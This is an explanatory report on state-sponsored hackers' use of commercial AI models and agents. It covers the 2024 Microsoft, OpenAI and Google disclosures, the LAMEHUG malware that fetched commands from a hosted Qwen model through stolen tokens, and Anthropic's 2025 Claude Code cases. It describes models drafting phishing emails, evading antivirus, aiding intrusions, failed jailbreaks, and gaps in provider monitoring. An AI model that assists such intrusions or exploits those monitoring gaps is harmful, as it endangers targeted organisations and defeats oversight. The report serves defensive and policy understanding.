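# State-sponsored hackers' use of commercial AI agents in cyber operations

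## State hackers, commercial models and the software that joins them

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that answer requests in words or computer code. Since February 2024, companies that sell access to these models have reported that hackers working for governments use them. The early reports described people asking a chatbot for help. From 2025 on, some groups connected a commercial model to hacking tools and let it do much of the work of breaking in. In the best-known case, from September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding assistant Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls the group GTG-1002.

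Those hackers wrote software around a product that any programmer can subscribe to, without altering the model itself. That matters to anyone who hopes to limit military AI by controlling models, though people still disagree about whether the resulting system counts as a military capability.

### The stages of an intrusion

In state hacking, the agency that wants the information usually chooses the target. The hackers then do reconnaissance, finding out which of the target's computers can be reached from the internet, what software runs on them, who works there and how the staff log in. Next they look for a weakness. It may be a flaw in a program (a vulnerability), which they take advantage of with code they write or borrow, called an exploit. Or it may be an employee they can trick into typing a password into a fake login page, which is called phishing.

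The hackers usually get in through something unimportant, such as an office worker's laptop or a forgotten server. To reach anything valuable, they steal credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) and use them to log in to other machines as if they were staff, which is called lateral movement. Once they reach the mailbox or database they came for, they copy the contents out, which is called exfiltration. Because breaking in again takes effort and risks discovery, they also leave themselves a way back, such as a spare account or an implant (a hidden program that waits for commands from a server they control). The order of these steps varies. Many groups secure their way back before they touch any data, and each newly captured machine needs a little reconnaissance.

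The standard catalogue of hackers' methods is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It divides hostile activity into 14 "tactics", or goals, from reconnaissance to impact, and lists dozens of techniques under some of them. The security vendor CyberArk defines persistence, for example, as maintaining a foothold, and impact as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

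Hackers use AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 into MITRE's ATT&CK scheme. Together the account holders had used Claude for all 14 tactics, but 69% had used it to develop capabilities, chiefly malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Those 54 averaged 56.4 out of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale, against 46.8 for the whole set. The percentages may not hold for hackers at large, because Anthropic sees only its own customers and chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Still, they point to a divide between hackers who have a model write something for later use and hackers who have it operate inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues also note that ATT&CK has no entry for software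 that links the stages without a person, which is the new element in the recent cases.

### Chatbots, agents and wrappers

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks a chatbot how to test the shop's checkout page. The chatbot returns a sensible list of tests, which a person then has to run.

An agent carries out the task itself. The company's programmers give the same model a goal (buy a pair of socks with a discount code and report anything that goes wrong) and a list of actions it may request, such as opening a page, clicking a button or filling in a box. The model's first reply is a request to open the shop's front page. Ordinary software opens the page and sends its contents back to the model, whose next reply is a request to click on some socks. After thirty rounds, the agent finds that the discount disappears when a customer changes the delivery address, and it files a bug report. Hannah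 Moran of Anthropic gave a short definition that the programmer Willison (2025) recorded at a conference, "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

The model in this example only produces text. The software around it turns that text into clicks, feeds back the results, keeps notes and determines when to stop. That software, together with the instructions it passes to the model, is the wrapper, though engineers more often call it a "harness" or "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and notes that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. Claude Code is a wrapper that Anthropic built for programmers, and hackers can add their own layer around it.

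The same model can produce very different results with different wrappers. An engineer at Anthropic twice gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same short request to build a program for making retro video games. In the first run a single agent did everything, while in the second the wrapper divided the job among a planner, a builder and a tester that clicked through the running program as a user would and reported bugs. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the games it made did not respond to the controls. The second run cost more than 20 times as much, but its program produced a game that the engineer could play. The comparison illustrates the effect but does not measure it, because it covered only one request and the engineer who built the wrapper also judged the results. When a stronger model, Opus 4.6, came out, the engineer could remove part of the wrapper because the new model no longer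 needed its work cut into small pieces.

Wrappers also matter in hacking because they can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI systems at the time ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors during long attacks. A wrapper can help by recording progress and giving the model one step at a time. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the holes, have published ready-made wrappers called offensive agent frameworks. Hackers can use these instead of writing their own, because a permitted test and a crime can involve the same commands.

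Changing the model itself means changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning does this by training the model further on chosen examples, which alters its habits and skills. It requires suitable data, computing power, and either a copy of the weights or a provider willing to run the training. A wrapper leaves the weights unchanged, and a small team can write one in ordinary code and often move it to a different model with modest changes.

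The distinction also determines who can monitor the hackers' use of a model. The weights of most leading commercial models stay on the provider's computers. A hacker's wrapper sends each request there over the internet, using an account or an API key (a credential that bills requests to a customer), and the provider's machines send back the answer. The provider can therefore log the requests, refuse them or close the account. If the hackers instead download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, no provider can see or block their requests.

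The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appears in several cases, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. A programmer writes a connector for a tool once, and any model product that supports the standard can then use it. In December 2025 the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), announced that Anthropic was giving the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, as well as Claude. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The tester in the video-game experiment and the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign all controlled their browsers through MCP connectors. MCP is so widely used that finding it in an attack reveals very little about the attacker.

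### Who the hackers work for

Some state hackers are soldiers. In 2018 American prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with breaking into the Democratic Party's computers. Others work for civilian agencies. The American and British governments attribute the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Others are contractors. Documents leaked in early 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, showed that it sold stolen data and hacking services to China's police, intelligence services and military. A contractor's link to the state can be unclear, since the firm may break in first and look for a government buyer afterwards. In this report, "state-sponsored" hackers work for a government or at its direction, and "state-linked" hackers have looser or less certain ties.

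A state may hack for espionage, sabotage or preparation for war. All of these require access, and hackers gain it in much the same way whatever they mean to do with it. The security firm Palo Alto Networks compares MITRE's catalogue of hacking tactics for office networks with the one for industrial plants. Nine of the 14 office tactics, including initial access, persistence and lateral movement, appear under the same names in the industrial list. Two industrial tactics, impairing the control of a physical process and disabling the safeguards that would respond, have no office counterpart.

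The blackout that Russian hackers caused in western Ukraine in December 2015 followed this pattern. They entered the power companies' networks through phishing emails and spent months inside, collecting credentials as spies would, before they opened the circuit breakers. Preparation for war can look even more like spying, because the hackers get in and then do nothing. In 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt the operators in a crisis.

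Espionage and sabotage intrusions share many techniques, so a defender who finds an intruder in a power company cannot tell from the techniques alone which one is intended. An AI agent that can carry out an espionage intrusion can also already do much of what sabotage requires. It may not be able to do the rest, because interfering with a turbine or a substation takes specialist knowledge that stealing email does not.

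### Disclosures and attribution

Nearly everything the public knows about these operations comes from threat-intelligence disclosures, in which a company describes attacks or misuse that it has detected. AI developers report on their own customers, security firms report on intrusions they have investigated, and government agencies publish similar warnings. Many disclosures include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that an attack left behind. Other defenders can search their own systems for these indicators. Kuehn (2023) explains that investigators use them to reconstruct an incident and match it to known groups.

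The evidence on an operation is fullest when both an AI developer and a security firm publish on it, because each sees a different part. The developer has the hackers' requests and the model's answers, and perhaps payment details and working hours, but it cannot directly see the victim's network. Anthropic acknowledged in the GTG-1002 case that it could see only the use of Claude. A security firm can examine the victim's machines and the malware, but it may be unable to tell whether a person or a model typed a given command.

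Disclosures also give a selective picture. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and gives responsibility as the reason for publishing them. Companies also have commercial motives to publish. A developer that reports a clever attack advertises its vigilance and, less directly, the power of its model, while a security firm sells protection against the threats it describes. Outsiders can rarely check either company's account because the company keeps the logs.

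Attribution means identifying who is behind an attack. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes between tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Analysts draw on technical traces, human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, and according to Lin, identifying the responsible party also involves legal and political questions. Analysts once also treated sophistication as a sign of state involvement, reasoning that only a state could afford a large team and custom tools. Anthropic now considers it an unreliable signal, since AI lets lone operators run campaigns that used to need many experts.

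Careful analysts state how confident they are in their judgements. At the security firm Sophos, high confidence means sound reasoning, consistent reports from several good sources, few gaps and little sign of deception, though the firm warns that such a judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration. Confidence differs from probability, so an analyst can think it very likely that a group is Russian but have low confidence in that view because it rests on a single source. The American intelligence standard, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* describes it, forbids analysts to state both confidence and probability in one sentence.

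Many public attributions are less explicit. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied official government statements and found that only some mention evidence or any degree of likelihood. Wording can also differ between publications. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE's entry on the same campaign uses the weaker description "a likely China nexus espionage actor".

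The disclosures vary so much in detail that comparing the cases means putting the same five questions to each:

- What did the wrapper do? It may have done no more than pass on a question, or it may have chosen the next step, run the tools and remembered the results for days.
- What did the model do? Writing a phishing email is a much smaller contribution than finding a way into a network and using it.
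- What did people do? Someone picked the target, and someone may have approved each escalation, corrected the model's mistakes or done the hard parts by hand.
- What did the provider see, and how soon? A provider that reads a month of requests after the theft has seen a great deal, too late to help the victim.
- How good is the evidence? That depends on who observed the operation, whether anyone independent could check the account, and how firmly the authors stand behind both the attribution and the claims about AI.

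## February 2024 to January 2025: state groups using chatbots for help

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that they had shut down the accounts of five state hacking groups. Western officials had been warning since the previous year that hackers were abusing chatbots, but had given few specifics. Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, said this was one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers use its technology, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools*. OpenAI described three more groups in October 2024, and in January 2025 Google published a larger study of its chatbot, Gemini.

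### The five groups

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, already tracked all five groups. It names hackers after weather, using a different type for each country. The table combines the accounts in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

| Group | Tie to a state | What it asked the models for |
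|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (also APT28 or Fancy Bear) | Russia: Unit 26165 of the GRU | Explanations of satellite communication and radar imaging; help with basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet (also Kimsuky) | North Korea | Names of think tanks and experts; explanations of published vulnerabilities; text probably intended for phishing emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm (also Imperial Kitten) | Iran: probably the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps | Phishing emails; help with code; ways for malware to escape detection |
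| Charcoal Typhoon (also Aquatic Panda) | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts and debugging; translation; text probably intended for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon (also Maverick Panda) | China | Information on intelligence agencies and prominent people; translation of technical papers; help with coding errors; ways to hide a running program |

Many of these requests resembled ordinary office work. Salmon Typhoon used the models largely as a search engine, and when it asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined to write it. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar may not have concerned hacking, since Microsoft thought they might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. Crimson Sandstorm's requests were more plainly hostile. The group used the models to write phishing emails, including one that tried to lure prominent feminists to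 a website the hackers had built, and asked how to switch off antivirus software.

Neither company thought the models had made much difference. Microsoft described the hackers as treating AI as "another productivity tool" and had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of existing non-AI tools. It had reached the same conclusion in earlier tests with outside experts.

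Those verdicts are mainly about novelty. A hacker who gets a working script in two minutes instead of an afternoon has gained no new capability but can attack more targets in a week, and neither company published an estimate of such gains in speed. Deccan Herald reported that neither Rotsted nor Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, would reveal how many accounts they had closed or how heavily the groups had used them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "groundless smears".

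Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer of AT&T, saw no immediately obvious threat from language models but predicted that they would eventually become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military, as Bajak (2024) reported in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI*.

### OpenAI's October 2024 cases

OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations between the start of 2024 and October. Most of the case studies in its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) concern propaganda, but three concern hackers: CyberAv3ngers, SweetSpecter and STORM-0817.

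CyberAv3ngers, which public reports link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. In November 2023 it attacked a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the following month it disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group often gets in through default or weak passwords and well-documented flaws. It asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices, for lists of electricity companies and common industrial equipment in Jordan, and for help with faulty scripts.

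OpenAI concluded that the group had learned nothing it could not have found with a search engine. That is probably right, but it is only partly reassuring, because looking up a password may be most of the skill needed to attack a waterworks that still uses the factory one. OpenAI also learned from the conversations about products that the group had not been known to target.

SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, asked about vulnerabilities in various programs and for ways to attack the systems of a well-known car manufacturer. It also asked which subjects would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that filters would not block it. Meanwhile, it was emailing malware to OpenAI's own staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages. OpenAI's security controls kept the emails from reaching the staff's work inboxes.

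The third group, the Iran-based STORM-0817, was developing fairly crude Android spyware to collect a victim's contacts, call logs, location and files. It was also writing a program to collect details of an Instagram user's followers, and appears to have tried it on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. Because the hackers pasted unfinished code into ChatGPT and asked for help with the server that would control the spyware, OpenAI could see the server's setup and the web domain they used for tests. OpenAI passed the technical traces to other companies before the system was fully operational.

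OpenAI placed most such requests in an "intermediate" phase of an operation, after the hackers have obtained internet access and email addresses but before they have released the finished malware. A provider that looks closely at requests from this phase may learn of malware before anyone uses it. But if the hackers ask only for general advice, the provider may learn very little about what they do later.

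### Google's study of Gemini

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) is the broadest survey from this period. Google's analysts, with help from language models, reviewed the prompts that known government-backed groups had entered into the Gemini web application. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research was conducted throughout 2024 (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*).

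Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users. It counted more than 20 groups from China, more than ten from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* (advanced persistent threats, or government-backed hacking groups) puts the total at more than 40. Google's figures for those four countries add up to at least 44, so the total across all countries must be higher.

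Iranian groups used Gemini the most. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian use. It used Gemini to research defence experts and publicly known vulnerabilities, and to polish phishing material, sometimes asking for a translation into fluent English. Other Iranian hackers asked about anti-drone systems and how to jam F-35 fighters.

Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. Many of their questions would be most useful to someone already inside a victim's network, such as how to install an Outlook plug-in on every computer without the users noticing. North Korean groups researched South Korean nuclear plants and asked for code to record from a webcam. They also drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries, which Google connected to North Korea's practice of placing IT workers in Western companies under false identities. The Russian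 groups made little use of Gemini, mostly for harmless purposes, though one used it to help rewrite published malware in another programming language.

Between them, the groups used Gemini for help at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft. At the later stages they asked how to extract emails from an account or upload large files to cloud storage, but they still had to carry out those steps themselves.

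Google did not find any group developing novel capabilities with Gemini or making original or persistent attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. A few hackers tried "jailbreaks", texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, that they had copied from the internet, but these failed. One group asked for a program to flood a website with traffic and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. This is Google's assessment of its own product, and it covers only the accounts that Google identified.

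According to Google, AI let hackers work faster and at higher volume but was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". The company thought the language models of the day were unlikely to give hackers breakthrough capabilities "on their own". It said new agentic systems were appearing daily and it expected hackers to adopt them.

### AI as an assistant

Google distinguished between hackers who use a model to speed up their own work and hackers who instruct a model or an agent to carry out the malicious act. The overwhelming majority of what it saw was of the first kind, as were the hacking cases that Microsoft and OpenAI had described. These cases are a baseline for the later ones because people did all the work that a wrapper would do.

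One Chinese group, for example, asked Gemini for a command that would identify the addresses of a network's administrators. A hacker then had to copy any command Gemini gave into the victim's network, run it, read the result and decide what to ask next. Google could read the request but could not have learned from it alone whose network this was or whether the command worked. With an agent, the results would also have passed through the model, and the provider's logs would have recorded the intrusion as it happened.

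None of the three companies described a state hacking group that had connected a model to its attack tools. Google, at least, could have missed one, because its study covered only the Gemini web application. A hacker writing software that calls a model would normally use the paid programming interface instead. The propaganda cases show that such software was already practical. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off an American operation that had used its programming interface to analyse social media posts and draft replies for around 150 accounts on X and Facebook. The accounts that OpenAI had identified then fell silent, and some resumed only in late August. A hacking group that lost its chatbot at that time could go back to using a search engine.

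These findings cover the models of 2023 and 2024 and how hackers used them. Later cases went further, and in November 2025 Google (2025) reported that hackers had begun deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Hackers have also continued to work in the older way. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still described attacks in which a person was typically involved throughout.

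### How the companies found the accounts

Many security experts were more interested in how Microsoft had caught the hackers than in what the hackers had asked, according to Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing*. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, Schneier (2024) argued that the companies could know what the hackers had asked only by spying on chatbot sessions. He was right that someone must have examined the sessions, since there is hardly another way to learn that a hacker requested an email aimed at feminists. But the companies' own accounts suggest that they usually knew whom they were looking for before they read anything.

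Microsoft provided the first lead in the February 2024 cases. The company was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states, along with the servers, addresses and online identities they used. It observed activity from this infrastructure and shared its findings with OpenAI, which searched its own service for matching accounts.

All three of OpenAI's October cases began with a tip. In the SweetSpecter case, an outside security team noticed the group's phishing emails to OpenAI's staff in May 2024 and warned the company. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. It then sorted through the accounts' conversations, using ChatGPT to translate and summarise them. Without the failed attack on its own employees, OpenAI might not have discovered these accounts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of our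 models* (February 2025) that its investigations benefit greatly from work shared by its peers.

Google could do more of this in-house because its threat analysts already followed state hackers across its other products. Some of the organisations that a North Korean group researched with Gemini were targets it had tried to hack in earlier campaigns, which Google had stopped. Google could also judge a request by who made it. When Chinese hackers asked for help with a common network tool that has legitimate uses, Google concluded that their purpose was malicious because it knew who they were.

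This method makes it fairly unlikely that the companies mistook a curious student for a spy, provided that the original identification was sound. OpenAI published little that would show whether it was. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes the accounts based on information from an unnamed "credible source", and says only that they "likely belonged to a suspected China-based adversary". OpenAI named a country for STORM-0817 but no government agency. Earlier public reporting had linked CyberAv3ngers to the Revolutionary Guard, and OpenAI again relied on a credible source to connect the accounts to the group.

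The method is also more likely to catch groups that security companies already know and that carelessly reuse their infrastructure. A new group, or a known one using a new account and an internet connection not previously linked to it, could ask the same questions without attracting attention. Such caution may explain the low Russian numbers in Google's study. Google suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian products, or running models on their own machines. It also suggested that they might simply prefer another Western company's model.

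## July 2025: Russian malware that took its commands from a hosted model

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware that sent requests from the victim's computer to a Chinese coding model and ran the commands that came back. CERT-UA named the malware LAMEHUG, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The hackers are believed to be Russian, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had no part in running the model they used. In the earlier cases, a hacker had to copy a chatbot's answer into the victim's network by hand, but LAMEHUG did this automatically.

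### The emails and the attribution

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA learned that someone posing as a ministry representative was emailing Ukrainian government bodies. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the attachment was a compressed file named to look like a PDF, and it contained a program. The hackers sent the emails from a hijacked account and ran the operation through legitimate servers they had also taken over. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state agency that oversees CERT-UA, identifies the targets as the security and defence sector.

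When someone opened the program, the malware displayed a real PDF as a distraction. *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis by the security-monitoring software maker Splunk, notes that the PDF's text seemed intended for a particular government department. Other copies posed as an "uncensored" AI image generator and did produce pictures on request while the theft went on in the background.

CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and that had earlier asked OpenAI's models about satellites and radar. CERT-UA gave no reasons, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Google later named APT28 without qualification. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) dates Google's discovery to June, before CERT-UA's,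 which suggests that Google had separate evidence, but Google did not publish its reasons either. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) also names APT28 without qualification, but ATT&CK compiles published reports and adds no new evidence. The choice of targets suggests that Russia was responsible, but does not show which of its agencies was involved.

The evidence about the malware itself is much better. Several security teams obtained and analyzed copies, and their accounts agree on the main points. They also published file fingerprints, so outsiders can check their findings, which wasn't possible in the chatbot cases.

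### Two requests and their replies

The hackers wrote LAMEHUG in the programming language Python. They gave it two requests in plain English in place of the list of Windows commands that malware of this kind would normally contain. The first request was for commands to record details of the computer, such as its hardware, running programs and network connections. The second was for commands to copy Office, PDF and text files from the folders where people usually keep them. LAMEHUG sent these requests over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model trained to write code, and ran whatever commands it returned. It then uploaded the results to a server that the hackers controlled.

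LAMEHUG ran the model's replies "blindly", in Google's description, and did not send the results back, so it was not an agent. The model translated two requests into commands and could not correct a mistake or choose a next step. The malware was a very simple wrapper, and people did everything else: they picked the targets, hijacked the email account, wrote the lure and set the order of events in advance. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, said the malware had no "intelligent control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*.

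The arrangement did have one advantage for the hackers. Antivirus software can often recognise malware by comparing a file with known examples, but this file lacked some of the most incriminating parts. The model supplied them later and could word them differently each time. Russo said that a scan of the file would reveal no malicious payload. He was wrong to say that it would also reveal no code for sending data out. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks, reproduces upload routines found in the malware, including the server's address and login details.

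The disguise also stopped working once the commands ran. Splunk intercepted the model's replies and found commands that used ordinary Windows utilities to list hardware and accounts and to copy files. Security software that monitors program behavior can flag such commands whether a person or a model wrote them. Splunk offered its customers 14 detection rules for LAMEHUG, including one that looks for scripts and command-line programs contacting Hugging Face, the platform through which the malware reached the model. That connection alone could reveal the malware in an office where nobody builds AI software.

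The model gave the hackers no new ability. Both requests were fixed and contained nothing about the victim's machine, so the hackers could have sent them to a model once, in advance, and pasted the answers into the malware. The malware would then have worked without Hugging Face and without the risk of a faulty reply. The samples could not react to anything they found on a computer, although Splunk describes LAMEHUG as adapting its behaviour to evade detection.

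### Who trained the model and who ran it

In the LAMEHUG case, three companies split the work of training the model, running it and managing the customers' accounts, whereas a single company does all three for ChatGPT or Gemini. The hackers apparently used other people's accounts.

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained the Qwen model and released its weights. NVIDIA's catalogue page *qwen2.5-coder-32b-instruct* lists it as downloadable under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Anyone can run a copy without contacting Alibaba, so Alibaba may not have seen any of LAMEHUG's requests. It had no account to close and could not recall copies already downloaded.

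Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share models. It also passes requests to companies that run those models for a fee. The web addresses Simonovich extracted from the malware show that LAMEHUG's requests for commands went through Hugging Face to one such company, Hyperbolic. Hyperbolic's service apparently produced the commands, though most accounts of the case mention only Hugging Face.

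A customer who reaches Hyperbolic this way does not need an account there, according to Hyperbolic's documentation. A Hugging Face token (its term for an API key) is enough, and Hugging Face bills the token's owner. Simonovich counted about 270 tokens in use, and Google thinks they were probably stolen. Neither explains where the hackers got them. Programmers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish, and SecurityWeek reported that the start-up Lasso found more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face tokens exposed this way in a search that began in November 2023.

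Hugging Face was in the best position to notice the malware, because each request passed through its systems with a token and an internet address. But the malware ran on the victims' computers, so the address would normally have belonged to a Ukrainian office and not to the hackers. Microsoft and OpenAI had caught APT28 and others by matching accounts to servers that known hackers used, but that method would have found no match here.

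Records were probably scarce as well. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* states that the company does not store the requests it routes or the replies, and that it keeps debugging logs, which contain no user data or tokens, for up to 30 days. If the same policy applied in mid-2025, Hugging Face could not have reviewed old requests after CERT-UA's warning in the way OpenAI had reviewed ChatGPT conversations. It could still have cancelled any tokens that researchers found in the malware.

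Hyperbolic's computers had to process the text of each request to answer it, but its *Serverless Inference* advertises "zero data retention", and its *Privacy FAQ* says that the company discards a customer's input after use. Hyperbolic also may not have known whose token was used for a request. The two requests themselves would have given a reader little cause for alarm, since an IT department might ask for the same commands to take an inventory or back up a computer. It was more suspicious that the same two requests kept arriving under different people's tokens, but a company would have had to compare requests across accounts as they came in to notice this.

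The owners of the tokens might have noticed an unfamiliar charge, but two short requests cost very little. The stolen documents went straight to the hackers' server, so none of these parties received them. The published accounts of LAMEHUG are therefore based on copies of the malware, not on any provider's logs.

Google was much better placed to deal with PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that it found in early June 2025. PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code repeatedly so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Because Google both trained and ran Gemini, it could disable the accounts and other assets behind the malware and then train the model to refuse similar requests. The file names suggested that ordinary criminals were behind PROMPTFLUX, and it could not yet break into anything.

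Some other designs give a provider even less to see than LAMEHUG did. PromptLock, a proof of concept for ransomware (malware that locks up files for payment), used an open-weight OpenAI model running locally (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*). QUIETVAULT, which Google observed in real operations, steals programmers' login tokens and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. Those requests would presumably look to a provider like a legitimate customer's.

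### A crude experiment on real targets

Simonovich concluded that APT28 was trying out an idea. The code was simple and lacked the evasion techniques he expected from the group, and the hackers did little to hide their use of an AI service. They had also made several versions that sent out stolen data in different ways, and Russia has a history of testing its hacking tools on Ukraine. Russo similarly called the campaign "fairly primitive" and a pilot. His team at MITRE had already built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory.

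Some of these reasons are weak. Russia was at war with Ukraine, so documents from Ukrainian defence officials would have been valuable whether or not the malware was a test. Hackers also routinely produce several versions of their malware. And Simonovich himself found that at least one version encoded its requests to obscure them, so the hackers made some effort at concealment. The better argument that the malware was an experiment is that using the model added a way for it to fail and brought little benefit. That makes most sense if the hackers wanted to learn how the technique worked.

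They tested it on real officials, though, with malware that could steal documents. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations, and that claim holds up. MITRE ATT&CK makes a broader claim, that LAMEHUG is the first known malware to build AI into its attack workflow, but an older program called MalTerminal contradicts this. SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research arm, found that MalTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or remote-control code on demand. MalTerminal probably dates from before November 2023, but there is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

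It is unknown whether LAMEHUG succeeded. CERT-UA did not say how many computers were infected or confirm any theft, and Google said only that APT28 had used the malware against Ukraine. Someone evidently thought it worth developing further, because Google found newer samples that were harder to analyse and communicated differently with the hackers' servers.

This type of malware has a weakness that better code may not fix. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, explains that it usually carries its API keys and requests inside the file, where researchers can search for them. If a provider cancels the keys, the malware can no longer get its commands, though a stock of 270 tokens would have let LAMEHUG keep working after losing a few. The two researchers searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and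 found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose authors had left a key in by mistake, but the search also turned up MalTerminal.

The technique was rare when LAMEHUG appeared. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including ones that merely used an AI company's name as bait. Only 12 had been found on customers' computers, where the company's ordinary detection methods caught them all, and Unit 42 describes none of the 12 as querying a model while running. Despite the report's date, its observations stop in June 2025, so they cannot show whether other hackers adopted the technique after LAMEHUG became public.

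## August 2025: a nine-month campaign against Vietnam and an extortion spree run through Claude Code

Unlike LAMEHUG, Claude Code is an agent, and a criminal was using it to break into organisations at about the same time, in mid-2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), released on 27 August, opens with that case. It also has a much shorter entry, less than a page, on a Chinese actor who used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnam.

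These are two of ten case studies. Four of the others concern fraud, including a chatbot that helped romance scammers flatter their victims. Another describes North Korean workers who used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies, and another describes a seller in Britain who charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware that Claude had largely written. Only the extortion and Vietnam cases describe hackers breaking into networks with Claude's help. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in a company video that cases like these are very rare.

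### Advice for a campaign in Vietnam

According to Anthropic, the hackers appear to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. The company does not say how many organisations were involved, or whether the "actor" was a team or one person. In a blog post summarising the report, Anthropic (2025) mentions only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". Anthropic cites no confirmation of the break-ins from a victim, a security firm or a government.

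Claude wrote the hackers programs to scan Vietnamese internet addresses and test websites for flaws. It also helped them crack passwords, gain administrator rights on Linux machines and hide where their connections came from. They gave it the results of their reconnaissance, and it helped them plan how to move through the networks. Anthropic describes Claude as an assistant in the campaign, and nothing in the entry indicates that Claude ran commands on a victim's machine.

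The hackers used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic does not name the two missing tactics or explain how it counted. A tactic may have counted even if the hackers asked Claude only one question about it, so the figure shows how widely they used Claude but not how much it helped them. Google had also seen hackers use Gemini at every stage of an attack, but that finding combined the activity of many groups.

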